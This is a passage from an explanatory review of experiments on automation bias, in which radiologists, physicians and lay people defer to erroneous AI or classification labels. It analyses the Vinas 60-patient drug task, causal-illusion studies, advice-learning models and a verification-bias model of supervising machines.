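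A smaller study provides the missing comparison with readers working without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), both with and without AI markings. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something that was not an aneurysm, such as a harmless variation in how an artery divides. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these ten scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false marking. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

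The false markings account for 40 percentage points of the inexperienced readers' suspicious ratings. Another 37% of their readings would have been rated suspicious anyway. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, too few to conclude that experienced radiologists are unaffected by false markings, especially given the mammography results.

Radiologists can also rely too little on AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, when both may rest on the same shadow in the image. These results are compatible with the mammography study because Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happens when a suggestion is wrong, while the average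 in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also includes good predictions that radiologists failed to use.

### Physicians advised by a language model

A language model's advice comes in fluent prose, often with reasons, and doctors can choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included critically evaluating a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the other half to a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

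Three blinded physicians marked the participants' reasoning. Participants given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the altered ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

Those averages understate the effect of the errors because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, its first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, a drop of nearly 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably larger.

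The course evidently did not protect these doctors completely. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the course helped at all. It also had no group working without a model, so its 14 points, like the drop in the mammography study, are the difference between performance with good advice and performance with bad advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested one way to reduce the effect, with 72 AI-trained physicians assessing six cases.

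Doctors also leave good advice from language models unused. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Either the physicians rejected correct suggestions or they did not get them from the model.

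### Why the rates do not average

In all of these experiments, people corrected some of the errors and let others stand, even when they had professional training or could see the correct answer. The numbers, however, measure different things.

| Reviewers | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,784 crowdworkers, emissions figures | 4 of the 7 scored | About one error in three missed | None |
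| 154 online participants, word puzzles | About half | 6% of correct first answers abandoned | 3% when the advice seemed to come from people |
| 1,339 teachers, one grade each | All | Harsh AI score: 1.58 points from the fair grade | 1.38 points under a colleague's name |
| 27 radiologists, mammograms | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | 20% to 46% rated correctly | 80% to 82% with right suggestions |
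| 9 readers, brain scans | 10 of 20 | 23% to 63% rated unremarkable | 60% to 63% without AI |
| 44 physicians, written cases | 3 of 6 | First diagnosis right in 76% of all six cases | 90% with error-free advice |

The teachers' result is a distance on a grading scale, and we can't convert it to a share of errors missed without knowing how many teachers left the 5 unchanged. The physicians' result mixes cases with and without errors. Researchers also differ in what they count as a failure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone. The same rule would have counted the very experienced readers' suspicious ratings of the brain scans as automation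 bias, although those readers gave just as many without the AI.

Planted errors were also far more common than a hospital or school would tolerate. They made up between 30% and 100% of the outputs that counted towards the results, because an experimenter who has only an hour with a radiologist needs enough errors to measure how often they are caught. A reviewer who expects few errors has good reason to flag fewer outputs, so the same people might well catch a smaller share of errors from a system that fails once in fifty cases.

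The overall share of errors that people miss depends on which errors the researchers plant, even within one experiment. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers would have missed about 18% of the errors if every wrong value had contained garbled digits, and about 69% if every wrong value had broken the emissions rules.

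## What do people learn when outcomes contradict an AI's classification?

Most of the reviewers in those experiments never found out which outputs were wrong, so they could repeat a mistake all session without any sign of it. In the 60-patient task, participants see a result after every decision, and the results are inconsistent with the labels. Vinas and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind with lay people, published in 2025, and two more with physicians, published in 2026. In all four, participants finished the task believing that the drug worked better for the patients with the favourable label.

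### One trial and the correct answers

In the physicians' version, the screen shows the AI's label and the name of an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". The result appears as soon as the doctor decides whether to give the drug. Patients with the two labels appear in random order. The researchers left out age, medical history and other illnesses so that doctors could use only the labels, the treatments and the outcomes.

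After the last patient, participants rate the drug's effectiveness for each category, with both questions on one screen, from 0 ("completely ineffective") through 50 ("moderately effective") to 100 ("completely effective"). The correct rating for both categories is the contingency in percentage points, which is 70 − 20 = 50 in the first experiment of each paper and 70 − 70 = 0 in the second. A participant who rates the categories differently still believes the classification, and one who rates both above the correct value overestimates the drug.

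The researchers programmed the 2025 task to keep the outcome totals close to the intended rates, which limited the risk that chance would produce misleading outcomes. They then checked the outcomes participants had actually seen and found that the rates differed little from those intended.

### Lay people with a scarce or an abundant budget

The 2025 paper began as a study of scarcity. Its main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when some health services gave older or disabled people lower priority on the assumption that scarce treatments would do more good for others. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a tight budget had improved people's judgment. Participants who felt short of money gave a useless medicine to fewer patients, saw more patients recover without it, and were less inclined to think it worked. The new experiments examined how a tight budget affects judgment when patients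 are also labeled.

The labels came from a "patient classification system", the general name for schemes hospitals use to sort patients by urgency or expected need. The researchers did not present the system in this study as an AI.

In the first experiment, 99 internet users with an average age of 28 imagined that they were doctors. They were told to heal as many patients as possible and manage the budget efficiently, and they knew that the drug was still unproven. A bar on the screen showed the money left. For the 47 people in the scarce group, each dose used a sixtieth of the bar, which turned orange and then red as it shrank. For the 52 in the abundant group, each dose used only a six-hundredth. Both groups could afford to treat all 60 patients (see also University of Deusto, 2025), so the scarce group felt short of money without having to refuse anyone.

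Vinas and colleagues predicted that the scarce group would save its doses for the "highly sensitive" patients and come to believe the drug worked less well for the "barely sensitive" ones. They expected the abundant group to treat both categories alike, notice that they responded alike, and rate the drug as equally effective for both.

The prediction for the scarce group was correct. These participants gave highly sensitive patients about as many doses as the abundant group did, but they gave far fewer to barely sensitive patients and rated the drug lower for those patients.

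The abundant group did treat the two categories about equally, trying the drug on many patients in each, and about 70% of the treated patients recovered in both. The group still judged the drug more effective for the highly sensitive patients. The gap between the two ratings was about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Vinas and colleagues call the result surprising and conclude that people judging the drug gave more weight to the classification in the instructions than to their own experience.

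"About equally" is an approximation, because participants in the abundant group may well have treated barely sensitive patients slightly less often. The gap in their treatment rates was 2.1 standard errors, which is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.155) but would have been on its own (p of about 0.04). This gap doesn't account for their beliefs, because treating somewhat fewer patients in a category does not lower the recovery rate among those who are treated.

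Equal treatment is less clearly a sign of doubt about the labels. The researchers suggest that the abundant group probably learned from experience that the drug worked similarly for everyone, and so partly disregarded the classification when deciding whom to treat. But people with plenty of medicine and an instruction to heal as many patients as possible have good reason to treat everybody, including those they expect to benefit less, so the ratings are better evidence of what this group believed.

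### When lay people tested a useless drug

The second experiment used a drug that had no effect. The participants were 170 psychology students, mostly women, with an average age under 19. The labels were now "sensitive" and "non-sensitive". The researchers set a high recovery rate of 70% because earlier work had found that people are more likely to believe a useless treatment works when many patients recover anyway.

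This time both budget groups gave non-sensitive patients fewer doses, and the scarce group cut back further. Both groups also judged the drug more effective for sensitive patients, although the correct rating was zero for everyone. Unlike in the first experiment, the abundant group distinguished between the categories, perhaps because "non-sensitive" suggests that the drug will not work at all, while "barely sensitive" suggests that it might work a little. Another possible reason is that withholding the drug did no harm in this experiment. The researchers changed several things at once, so the different sample could also be responsible.

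Once again, feeling short of money led participants to rate the drug lower than participants who felt they had plenty, but only for non-sensitive patients. These lower ratings were closer to the truth. For sensitive patients, the two groups gave similar ratings, well above zero, so the benefit of scarcity found in the earlier experiment did not extend to patients with the favourable label.

According to the University of Deusto's summary of both experiments, participants gave less treatment to patients labelled less sensitive, "especially when resources were scarce". That is accurate for the doses, but in both experiments even participants with abundant resources formed the false belief about who benefits.

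### Physicians and an AI's labels

In the 2026 experiments, people who treat patients for a living did the same task, and they were also told that an AI agent had produced the labels. The first experiment had 105 participants after exclusions. They averaged 13 years of professional experience, and just over a quarter worked in general medicine. The second had 118 participants, who averaged nearly 11 years of experience.

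All of them came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and reported their own profession. The researchers used the site's filter for doctors and then asked two further questions about participants' work. They rightly argue that people are unlikely to misremember or deceive themselves about their own job, but someone could still have claimed to be a doctor in order to take part. If many did, the results would be weaker evidence about physicians.

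| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: drug works equally for all** | | | |
| Treatment rate, P(C) | 0.893 | 0.557 | |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2: drug does nothing** | | | |
| Treatment rate, P(C) | 0.783 | 0.368 | |
| Average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In Experiment 1, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 labeled as having low sensitivity. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, treating ten fewer patients led to about five fewer recoveries per doctor. In a real hospital, this would amount to denying a group of patients an effective treatment because of a false label.

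On average, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness almost exactly right, at 51, for patients falsely labelled "lowly sensitive", but nearly 20 points too high for those labelled "highly sensitive". The harm, however, fell on the lowly sensitive patients. Most of the highly sensitive patients received the drug, while doctors withheld it from 13 of the 30 lowly sensitive patients even though they rated it, on average, as moderately effective for them.

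Most doctors may not have worked out the right answer, even though their average rating for lowly sensitive patients was 51. The ratings had a standard deviation of 24 points, so if they roughly followed a normal curve, about a third of the doctors were more than 24 points from the average. Someone with no clear idea might also choose 50 because it is the middle of the scale. The second experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that most doctors had worked out the answer.

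### When physicians tested a useless drug

In Experiment 2, the doctors wrongly thought that the drug worked and that it worked better for highly sensitive patients. Vinas and colleagues found that the average ratings for both groups of patients were significantly above zero. That test is easy to pass, because ratings could not go below zero and so every error raised the average. The size of the error is more informative. The doctors gave the ineffective drug an average of 68 points for highly sensitive patients and 47 for the patients it was supposed to help least.

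DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), a trade press account, describes the doctors as overlooking "evidence that their patients had not healed", but 70% of the patients healed. A doctor who gave the drug usually saw it appear to work. The doctor could discover that it was useless only by noticing that untreated patients did just as well, which is harder to spot than a run of failures.

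The true effectiveness of the drug fell by 50 points between the two experiments, but the doctors' ratings hardly changed. They were 2 points lower for highly sensitive patients and 4 points lower for lowly sensitive ones, differences small enough to be due to chance. Doctors rated the drug near 50 for lowly sensitive patients both when that was correct and when it was badly wrong, so the accuracy of that rating in Experiment 1 looks like a coincidence.

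The doctors' treatment decisions changed more than their stated views. They treated 89% of high-sensitivity patients when the drug worked and 78% when it did not. For low-sensitivity patients, the rates were 56% and 37%. Both differences are more than four times their standard error, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Doctors may have become more willing to withhold the drug as they saw untreated patients recover, without concluding that it was useless. The comparison is only tentative evidence that the doctors paid some attention to outcomes, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and did not make the comparison themselves.

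The ratings also depend on what the doctors took "effective" to mean. The correct answers of 50 and 0 assume that a doctor subtracts the recovery rate without the drug. A doctor who considered only how many treated patients recovered would answer 70 in both experiments, close to the 69.5 and 67.6 that the doctors gave for the highly sensitive patients. If the doctors read the question this way, they were about right for those patients and underrated the drug for the others. Their belief in the useless drug would then come partly from how they understood the question. This reading would not explain the gap of about 20 points between the two categories, because recovery rates were the same for both labels, with and without the drug.

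### How many doctors believed the labels, and how firmly

The averages could come from nearly all the doctors rating the drug somewhat higher for highly sensitive patients, or from a minority rating it much higher. The effect sizes give a rough idea of how many did. In both experiments, the average gap between a doctor's two ratings was about 0.7 of the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps followed a normal curve, about three in four doctors rated the drug higher for highly sensitive patients, and one in four rated it the same or lower. This fits the paper's statement that "most" participants failed to override the classification, though a sizeable minority may have overridden it.

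Nobody asked the doctors what they expected before the first patient, so the ratings cannot show how much the outcomes changed their minds. A doctor who finished by rating the drug 70 for one group and 51 for the other might have started out expecting 80 and 30, in which case she learned a good deal, though not enough. She might also have expected 70 and 51 from the start and learned nothing about the labels. The experiments show that the false belief remained at the end, but they do not show that people learned nothing.

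Doctors who gave more doses to patients with low sensitivity tended to rate the drug more highly for them, with a correlation of 0.40 in Experiment 1 and 0.57 in Experiment 2. The correlation was weaker for highly sensitive patients, at 0.15 (not significant) and 0.23. Giving more doses may have raised doctors' opinion of the drug, or a higher opinion may have led them to give more doses. Vinas and colleagues favour the first explanation but acknowledge that their design cannot establish it.

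### Doctors' opinions of the AI

After seeing all 60 outcomes, the doctors in Experiment 1 also rated how reliable the AI's classification had been, from 1 ("very unreliable") to 5 ("very reliable"). The average rating was 3.65, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", even though the labels were unrelated to who would benefit. This is the most direct evidence that many of the doctors had not detected the problem with the system as a whole.

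They then filled in a standard questionnaire on attitudes to AI, with 12 positive and eight negative statements. The researchers had predicted that doctors who liked AI, or thought this particular system reliable, would distinguish more sharply between the two groups of patients.

The results did not support the prediction. A doctor's reliability rating had almost no connection with how much the label affected her treatment decisions (p = 0.84). The connection with positive attitudes to AI was not quite significant (p = 0.07), though a modest link could easily go undetected in a sample of 105. The researchers concluded that neither measure mattered and dropped both from the second experiment.

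Oddly, doctors who thought poorly of the classification followed it about as much as those who thought well of it. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people may have automatic attitudes to technology that differ from the ones they report. A simpler possible explanation is that doubting the AI didn't give a doctor another way to judge the patient on her screen. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures could look at the table again if they doubted the AI, and the sceptics among them let fewer errors through. A doctor in the 60-patient task had no table to check, so if she set the label aside, she could use only her memory of earlier patients.

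### Were physicians any better than lay people?

Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians had the same tendency as the general population. DHInsights goes slightly further, reporting that doctors appeared no better than non-professionals at identifying the AI's classification errors. No single experiment tested both groups, so they can only be compared across papers.

One way to do this is to express each gap between the labels in standard deviations, as the paper on physicians does. For the lay groups, dividing the published test statistic by the square root of the group's size gives an approximate equivalent. A value of 0 would mean participants did not, on average, distinguish between the two labels.

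| | Gap in treatment rate | Gap in effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug works (Experiment 1)** | | |
| Lay people, scarce budget | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Lay people, abundant budget | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Physicians | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Drug does nothing (Experiment 2)** | | |
| Lay people, scarce budget | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Lay people, abundant budget | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Physicians | 0.9 | 0.7 |

These results do not suggest that medical training helped. The physicians' figures are never better than those of the lay people with an abundant budget, who are the fairer comparison because the physicians' task, as the paper describes it, set no budget. When the drug worked, those lay people treated the two categories almost alike, while physicians withheld it from many patients in the low-sensitivity category.

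We can't conclude that it made things worse. The physicians were older than the students and internet users, saw differently worded labels and believed that an AI had produced them. They may also be more reluctant to give an unproven drug to someone who seems unlikely to benefit, which would widen the gap between their treatment rates for patients who seem likely and unlikely to benefit, even if they were no more gullible.

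The task also removed doctors' main advantage, which is being able to check the AI's advice against what they know. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did, but they had a scan to look at. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that experienced physicians also deferred to incorrect AI advice less than medical students did in a diagnostic task. The researchers attribute this to experts' ability to compare the AI's reasons with what they already know. Nobody knows anything about Lyndsay syndrome, and the AI gave no reasons. The 60-patient task therefore measures whether doctors are better than other people at learning from a series of outcomes, a skill that medical practice may not teach. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with training in clinical research might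 do better, but they did not test this.

### Was it reasonable to trust the AI?

The instructions described the drug as unproven but did not say whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed the AI had already been validated, and might have taken the outcomes more seriously if the instructions had called it experimental. Doctors also learn not to abandon established guidelines because of a few cases, since a guideline usually rests on far more patients than one doctor will see. Someone with that habit who defers to an apparently official classification for an unfamiliar disease may be acting sensibly. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* acknowledges that its results cannot fully separate this kind of deference from bias.

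The paper replies that deference to the AI might justify what the doctors did but not what they concluded, because the final questions asked how well the drug worked in each category and the doctors had just seen 60 relevant outcomes. This reply is somewhat convincing, particularly for Experiment 2, where the instructions gave no assurance that the drug worked. Trust in the AI's labels therefore cannot fully explain why doctors rated a useless drug at 47 for the patients who were supposed to respond least. The reply is less convincing about the labels themselves, since a doctor who is confident in a validated system needs more evidence to give it up than one who has no opinion of it.

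DHInsights calls the doctors' behaviour "professional laziness". The experiments did not measure effort, and a doctor could have thought hard about every patient and still got the ratings wrong.

### An effect of AI, or of any official label?

Lay people believed the false labels in 2025 without any mention of AI, and physicians believed similar labels in 2026 when the instructions attributed them to an AI. Both groups were given an authoritative classification in advance, so the same thing might happen with a triage nurse's category or a printed hospital protocol. Vinas and colleagues argue that an AI source could make the problem worse, because people, including health professionals, tend to rely too much on automated systems. Their experiments can't show whether it does, because every physician was told the labels came from an AI.

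To find out, an experimenter would have to give some doctors the same labels but attribute them to another source. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) made this kind of comparison for single diagnoses. In the study, 372 Danish primary care physicians read written cases of possible urinary tract infection and then saw a diagnostic signal. Some were told it was an AI's prediction and others that it was the result of a dipstick, a common urine test, with the same accuracy in both cases. In the 60-patient task, the experimenter could tell half the doctors that the labels came from a panel of specialists. A further group could see the patients without labels, which would show how highly doctors rate the drug when they haven't been told which patients to expect it to help.

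None of the four experiments included a correct classification either, an omission the 2025 paper acknowledges. If participants were learning from outcomes, the gap between their two ratings should end up wider when the drug really did work better for highly sensitive patients than when the labels were false. If the gap were the same in both cases, the 60 patients they had treated would have had no effect on their final beliefs about the labels.

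## Why does contradicting evidence fail to correct the belief?

The physicians in the 60-patient task saw every outcome and still believed the labels at the end. Vinas and colleagues name three possible causes: automation bias, causal illusion, and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Automation bias explains little here because it is mostly a name for the behaviour in question, and lay people behaved the same way when nobody had mentioned automation. Confirmation bias and causal illusion describe how a label might change the evidence a doctor collects or how she interprets it. Research on advice-taking suggests that advice can also change how good an outcome seems, and a model of people supervising machines shows what happens when they never see some of the outcomes. The simplest possibility is that participants believed the labels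 strongly from the start and 60 patients were too few to change their minds.

### Recoveries under each label

Multiplying the doctors' average treatment rates by the recovery rates the researchers set gives the number of recoveries the average doctor could expect to see.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: drug works equally for all** | | | |
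| "Highly sensitive" | 18.8 of 26.8 | 0.6 of 3.2 | 19.4 of 30 (65%) |
| "Lowly sensitive" | 11.7 of 16.7 | 2.7 of 13.3 | 14.4 of 30 (48%) |
| **Experiment 2: drug does nothing** | | | |
| "Highly sensitive" | 16.4 of 23.5 | 4.6 of 6.5 | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| "Lowly sensitive" | 7.7 of 11.0 | 13.3 of 19.0 | 21 of 30 (70%) |

In Experiment 1, a doctor who checks the AI by asking which patients got better will conclude that it was right, because 65% of the highly sensitive patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. But she produced that difference herself by giving the drug to ten more of the highly sensitive patients. Vinas and colleagues predicted that doctors would rate the drug lower for lowly sensitive patients because they would see fewer of those patients recover.

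Counting recoveries by label cannot fully explain the false belief. In Experiment 2 the drug did nothing, so 70% of patients recovered under each label however the doctor distributed the doses. A doctor who counted recoveries by label would have found no difference, yet the two effectiveness ratings differed by about 20 points, slightly more than the 18.5 points in Experiment 1. If counting recoveries had contributed much to the false belief, the gap should have shrunk.

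The doctors' choices also left them with little to compare. In Experiment 1, doctors withheld the drug from only three highly sensitive patients on average, so they had only those three cases from which to learn how such patients fare without it. Someone who wanted to test the labels would have withheld it from more of them.

Vinas and colleagues attribute this pattern of treatment to confirmation bias, but a doctor with no wish to prove the AI right could also produce it. If she believes the labels and wants her patients to recover, she could reasonably give the drug to those who should benefit most. The researchers did not ask doctors why they chose the patients they treated. A future experiment could test the two explanations by paying some participants for the accuracy of their final ratings and others for the number of patients healed. If the first group still withheld the drug mainly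 from patients labelled less sensitive, the desire to heal would be a less likely explanation. The goal does seem to matter, since Vinas and colleagues note in their paper on lay people that instructions emphasising healing typically lead to stronger causal illusions.

### Many treated patients who recover

Causal illusions are strongest when the supposed cause and the outcome are both frequent, because the two then often occur together by chance. In Experiment 2, the average doctor saw about 16 apparent successes for the drug, meaning patients who took it and recovered, among high-sensitivity patients and about eight among low-sensitivity patients.

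If the doctor overlooked the patients who recovered without the drug, it would seem to work. But that alone would not produce different ratings for the two labels, because 70% of treated patients recovered under both. For the ratings to differ, the doctor must be influenced by the number of apparent successes as well as the rate. *The dark side of cognitive illusions* (Yarritu, Matute and Luque, 2015) provides evidence that people are influenced by the number. In the study, 147 university students saw the records of 100 fictitious patients, 70% of whom recovered whether or not they had taken a medicine. For half the students, 80% of the patients had taken the medicine, and for the other half, 20% had. The first group rated the useless medicine at 65 out of 100 and the second at 48.

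These students only watched, so their beliefs about the medicine could not have affected who took it. That makes the result stronger evidence than the correlations among the physicians. Even without labels, the difference in how often patients took the medicine moved the ratings by 17 points.

The students' ratings are close to the 68 and 47 that the physicians gave in Experiment 2, after treating 78% and 37% of the patients in the two categories. If ratings rise linearly with the share of patients treated, the students' results imply that the difference in the physicians' treatment rates accounts for about 12 of the 20 points between their ratings. This estimate is rough because the students saw more patients, judged one medicine at a time and answered a differently worded question. It suggests that much of the physicians' apparent faith in the label could have come from how often they treated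 patients in each category.

Yarritu and colleagues then tested whether an illusion interferes with later learning. Both groups saw the same 100 new patients, half of whom took the useless medicine together with a second one. Of the patients who took both, 90% recovered, compared with 70% of those who took neither, so the second medicine did work. The students who had formed the stronger illusion rated the second medicine at 67, and the others rated it at 74.

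In what psychologists call cue competition, people who already credit one cause with an outcome have less reason to credit another that appears alongside it. In a hospital, a doctor who is convinced that an AI-recommended drug is curing her patients might fail to notice that a change in nursing care is responsible. The students with the stronger illusion rated the second medicine lower than those with the weaker illusion, but the difference was small and only just significant. Without a group that had skipped the first phase, the researchers could not tell whether the stronger illusion had lowered one rating or the weaker illusion had raised the other. Both ratings were also far above the 20 percentage points by which the second medicine improved recovery, so the students with the stronger illusion were more accurate by the standard used in the 60-patient task.

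In the experiment's second phase, nobody took the useless medicine by itself, so the students saw nothing new that could have changed their minds about it. The experiment therefore does not show that a causal illusion persists when people see evidence against it.

### Outcomes that seem better after advice

The label affected what doctors saw, but advice may also change how people value an outcome after seeing it. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) had 21 people choose repeatedly from four decks of cards that produced gains and losses. Before starting, each person received one recommendation from an earlier player, who had marked a deck on a form and had a motive to advise well.

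Participants took 41.5% of their cards from the recommended deck and 21.5% from another deck with the same payoffs. They preferred the recommended deck throughout the experiment, even though each card gave them information about the real value of its deck.

To explain why the preference lasted, Biele and colleagues compared several models of learning. Most such models assume that people keep a running estimate of what each option is worth and adjust it after every outcome. Pereg, Hertz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes*, give the standard rule, which in words is:

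new value = old value + α × (payoff − old value)

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one outcome moves the estimate. The outcome-bonus model of Biele and colleagues adds a fixed amount, *b*, to every payoff from the recommended option:

new value = old value + α × (payoff + *b* − old value)

Suppose α is 0.2, *b* is 3 and a player starts by valuing both decks at 0. She then loses 2 points on each. Her value for the ordinary deck falls to 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. Her value for the recommended deck rises to 0.2 × (−2 + 3) = 0.2, so a loss has made her like it more. More draws do not correct the error, because her estimate settles around the recommended deck's average payoff plus 3.

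If the advice had only given the deck a head start, its influence would have faded. With the same learning rate, each draw removes a fifth of the remaining advantage, so only about 11% is left after ten draws. The two accounts therefore predict different behaviour over a long series of choices. Biele and colleagues found that models with an outcome bonus fitted the participants' choices much better than one in which people learned only from their own experience, and that leaving out the bonus worsened the fit more than leaving out the head start. Brain scans were also consistent with an outcome bonus. In two regions that respond to rewards, activity was higher for both gains and losses when the player had followed the advice.

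In computer simulations, learners with an outcome bonus usually earned more than learners with a head start, even when half the advice was bad. Those with the bonus did worse only when the task was difficult and the bonus was so large that a bad option seemed better than a good one.

If the model holds for the 60-patient task, doctors who gave the drug to a patient the AI had marked as likely to benefit would value a recovery more and give a failure less weight. Nobody has tested this. In the card experiment, human advisers told participants once which deck to choose, whereas the AI labelled each patient and left the decision to the doctor. Only five of the 21 participants in the card experiment received bad advice, so it provides little evidence about how long a bonus lasts when the adviser is wrong.

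Pereg and colleagues studied repeated advice from a computer-generated "teacher". Their 153 participants chose between two cards for a reward of $0 or $1, and saw the teacher's recommendation on 60% of trials. They chose the recommended card 66% of the time when they could see the recommendation, compared with 48% when it was hidden. Their choices fitted a mixture of three influences: learning which cards paid well, learning whether following this teacher paid off, and a constant tendency to follow advice regardless of earlier outcomes.

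That constant tendency could explain why a doctor keeps treating according to the labels even after she has begun to doubt them, but not why she would rate the drug differently afterwards. In this model, the tendency affects choices but not the learned values of the cards, whereas an outcome bonus changes those values.

### Outcomes the supervisor never sees

People who supervise real AI systems often learn whether the system was right only if they act. A doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient had cancer, but if she sends the patient home, she may never find out. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model, with no human participants, to work out what such a supervisor comes to believe about a machine.

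For each patient, the supervisor has her own reading and the machine's, each either positive or negative. Her belief, *b*, is the probability she assigns to the machine being better than she is rather than worse. She uses both readings and *b* to work out the patient's chance of having cancer, and orders a biopsy if that chance is high enough. If she orders one, she learns whether the patient has cancer and updates *b* by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If she doesn't, *b* stays the same. This is called verification bias in the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*.

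An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have cancer, and the supervisor orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is at least 25%. She classifies 80% of patients correctly, whether or not they have cancer. The machine classifies either 90% or 70% correctly, and she has to find out which. With these numbers, the model divides her behaviour into three ranges:

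- If she is at least 71% sure that the machine is better, she follows it whenever they disagree.
- If she is at most 25% sure, she follows her own reading.
- In between, she orders a biopsy only when both readings are positive.

Suppose the machine is the better one and she begins by following it. For every 100 patients, it will call for 18 biopsies correctly and eight wrongly. Each correct call multiplies her odds that the machine is better by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm divides them by three, because a worse machine would raise false alarms three times as often. If she starts out 80% sure, one correct call raises her confidence to 84% and one false alarm lowers it to 57%. The eight false alarms outweigh the 18 correct calls, even though both occur at the rate expected of the better machine.

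She loses confidence because she never sees the machine's 72 correct decisions not to operate. Once her confidence falls below 71%, she stops following the machine and orders a biopsy only when she and the machine agree. Most false alarms then go unexamined and the biopsies mostly confirm the machine's calls, so her confidence rises until she follows it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the condition is rare enough, a supervisor whose machine is better than she is alternates this way forever.

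When the condition is common, a supervisor can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a worse machine is better. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients need the procedure, and she goes ahead with it when she puts the chance that a patient needs it at 60% or more. If she follows the machine that is right only 70% of the time, she sees 49 correct calls and nine false alarms, which together multiply her odds that it is the better machine by about 11. She never finds out that it wrongly sent 21 patients home. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that above a certain frequency of the condition, a supervisor with a worse machine will eventually become certain either that it is worse or that it is better, and either can happen.

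Neuroscience News quotes Gurkan saying that people lack opportunities to learn from a machine "unless they account for its advice continually." The paper's theorems suggest that always following the machine is not enough. If the condition is rare, a supervisor who never overrules a better machine still becomes convinced that it is worse than she is, because she learns only about its positive calls. She eventually learns whether the machine is better or worse if she instead decides entirely on her own reading and notes what the machine would have done.

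In the 60-patient task, the outcome appeared on the screen whether or not the doctor gave the drug, so missing feedback of this kind cannot explain the results. Outside the laboratory, a doctor who withholds a drug because of a label may never learn the patient's outcome, and would then have even less evidence against the label than the participants had.

### The label as a prior belief

Participants read about the labels before they treated anyone. If they firmly believed the labels from the start, the gap between their ratings may have been larger at first and narrowed by the end. Vinas and colleagues likewise attribute the ratings of the lay participants with abundant budgets mainly to the instructions.

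*Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people check AI output, treats trust in a similar way. A person first estimates an assistant's reliability from what she has heard about its error rate, then updates that estimate each time she learns whether a verdict was right. Someone who has heard that the assistant is always right starts at 100%. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* provides some evidence that the starting point matters. It reports that students adopted less of an AI's bias when they were warned about errors.

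In that model, every verdict eventually proves right or wrong, so errors lower the estimate. The 60-patient task gave doctors no such signal, because no single recovery could show that a label was wrong. A doctor might still have kept score by counting a label as right when a patient labelled highly sensitive recovered or one labelled less sensitive didn't. In Experiment 1, the average doctor would have counted about 35 of the 60 labels (58%) as right. She would have had no clear reason to lower her opinion of the AI, especially if she had expected a new drug to fail some of the time.

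The way the researchers asked about the drug may also have encouraged participants to rely on the labels. Both questions appeared on one screen, and each asked how well the drug worked for a category whose name implied the answer. Someone who couldn't remember the outcomes well might have reasoned that a drug must work better for "highly sensitive" patients than for "lowly sensitive" ones. In that case, the label would have affected her answer but not what she noticed during the task. An experimenter could test this by calling the categories "blue" and "green" while participants treated the patients, and revealing only at the end which group the AI considered more sensitive. If the ratings still differed, participants must have based their answers on the label.

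### What equal treatment rules out

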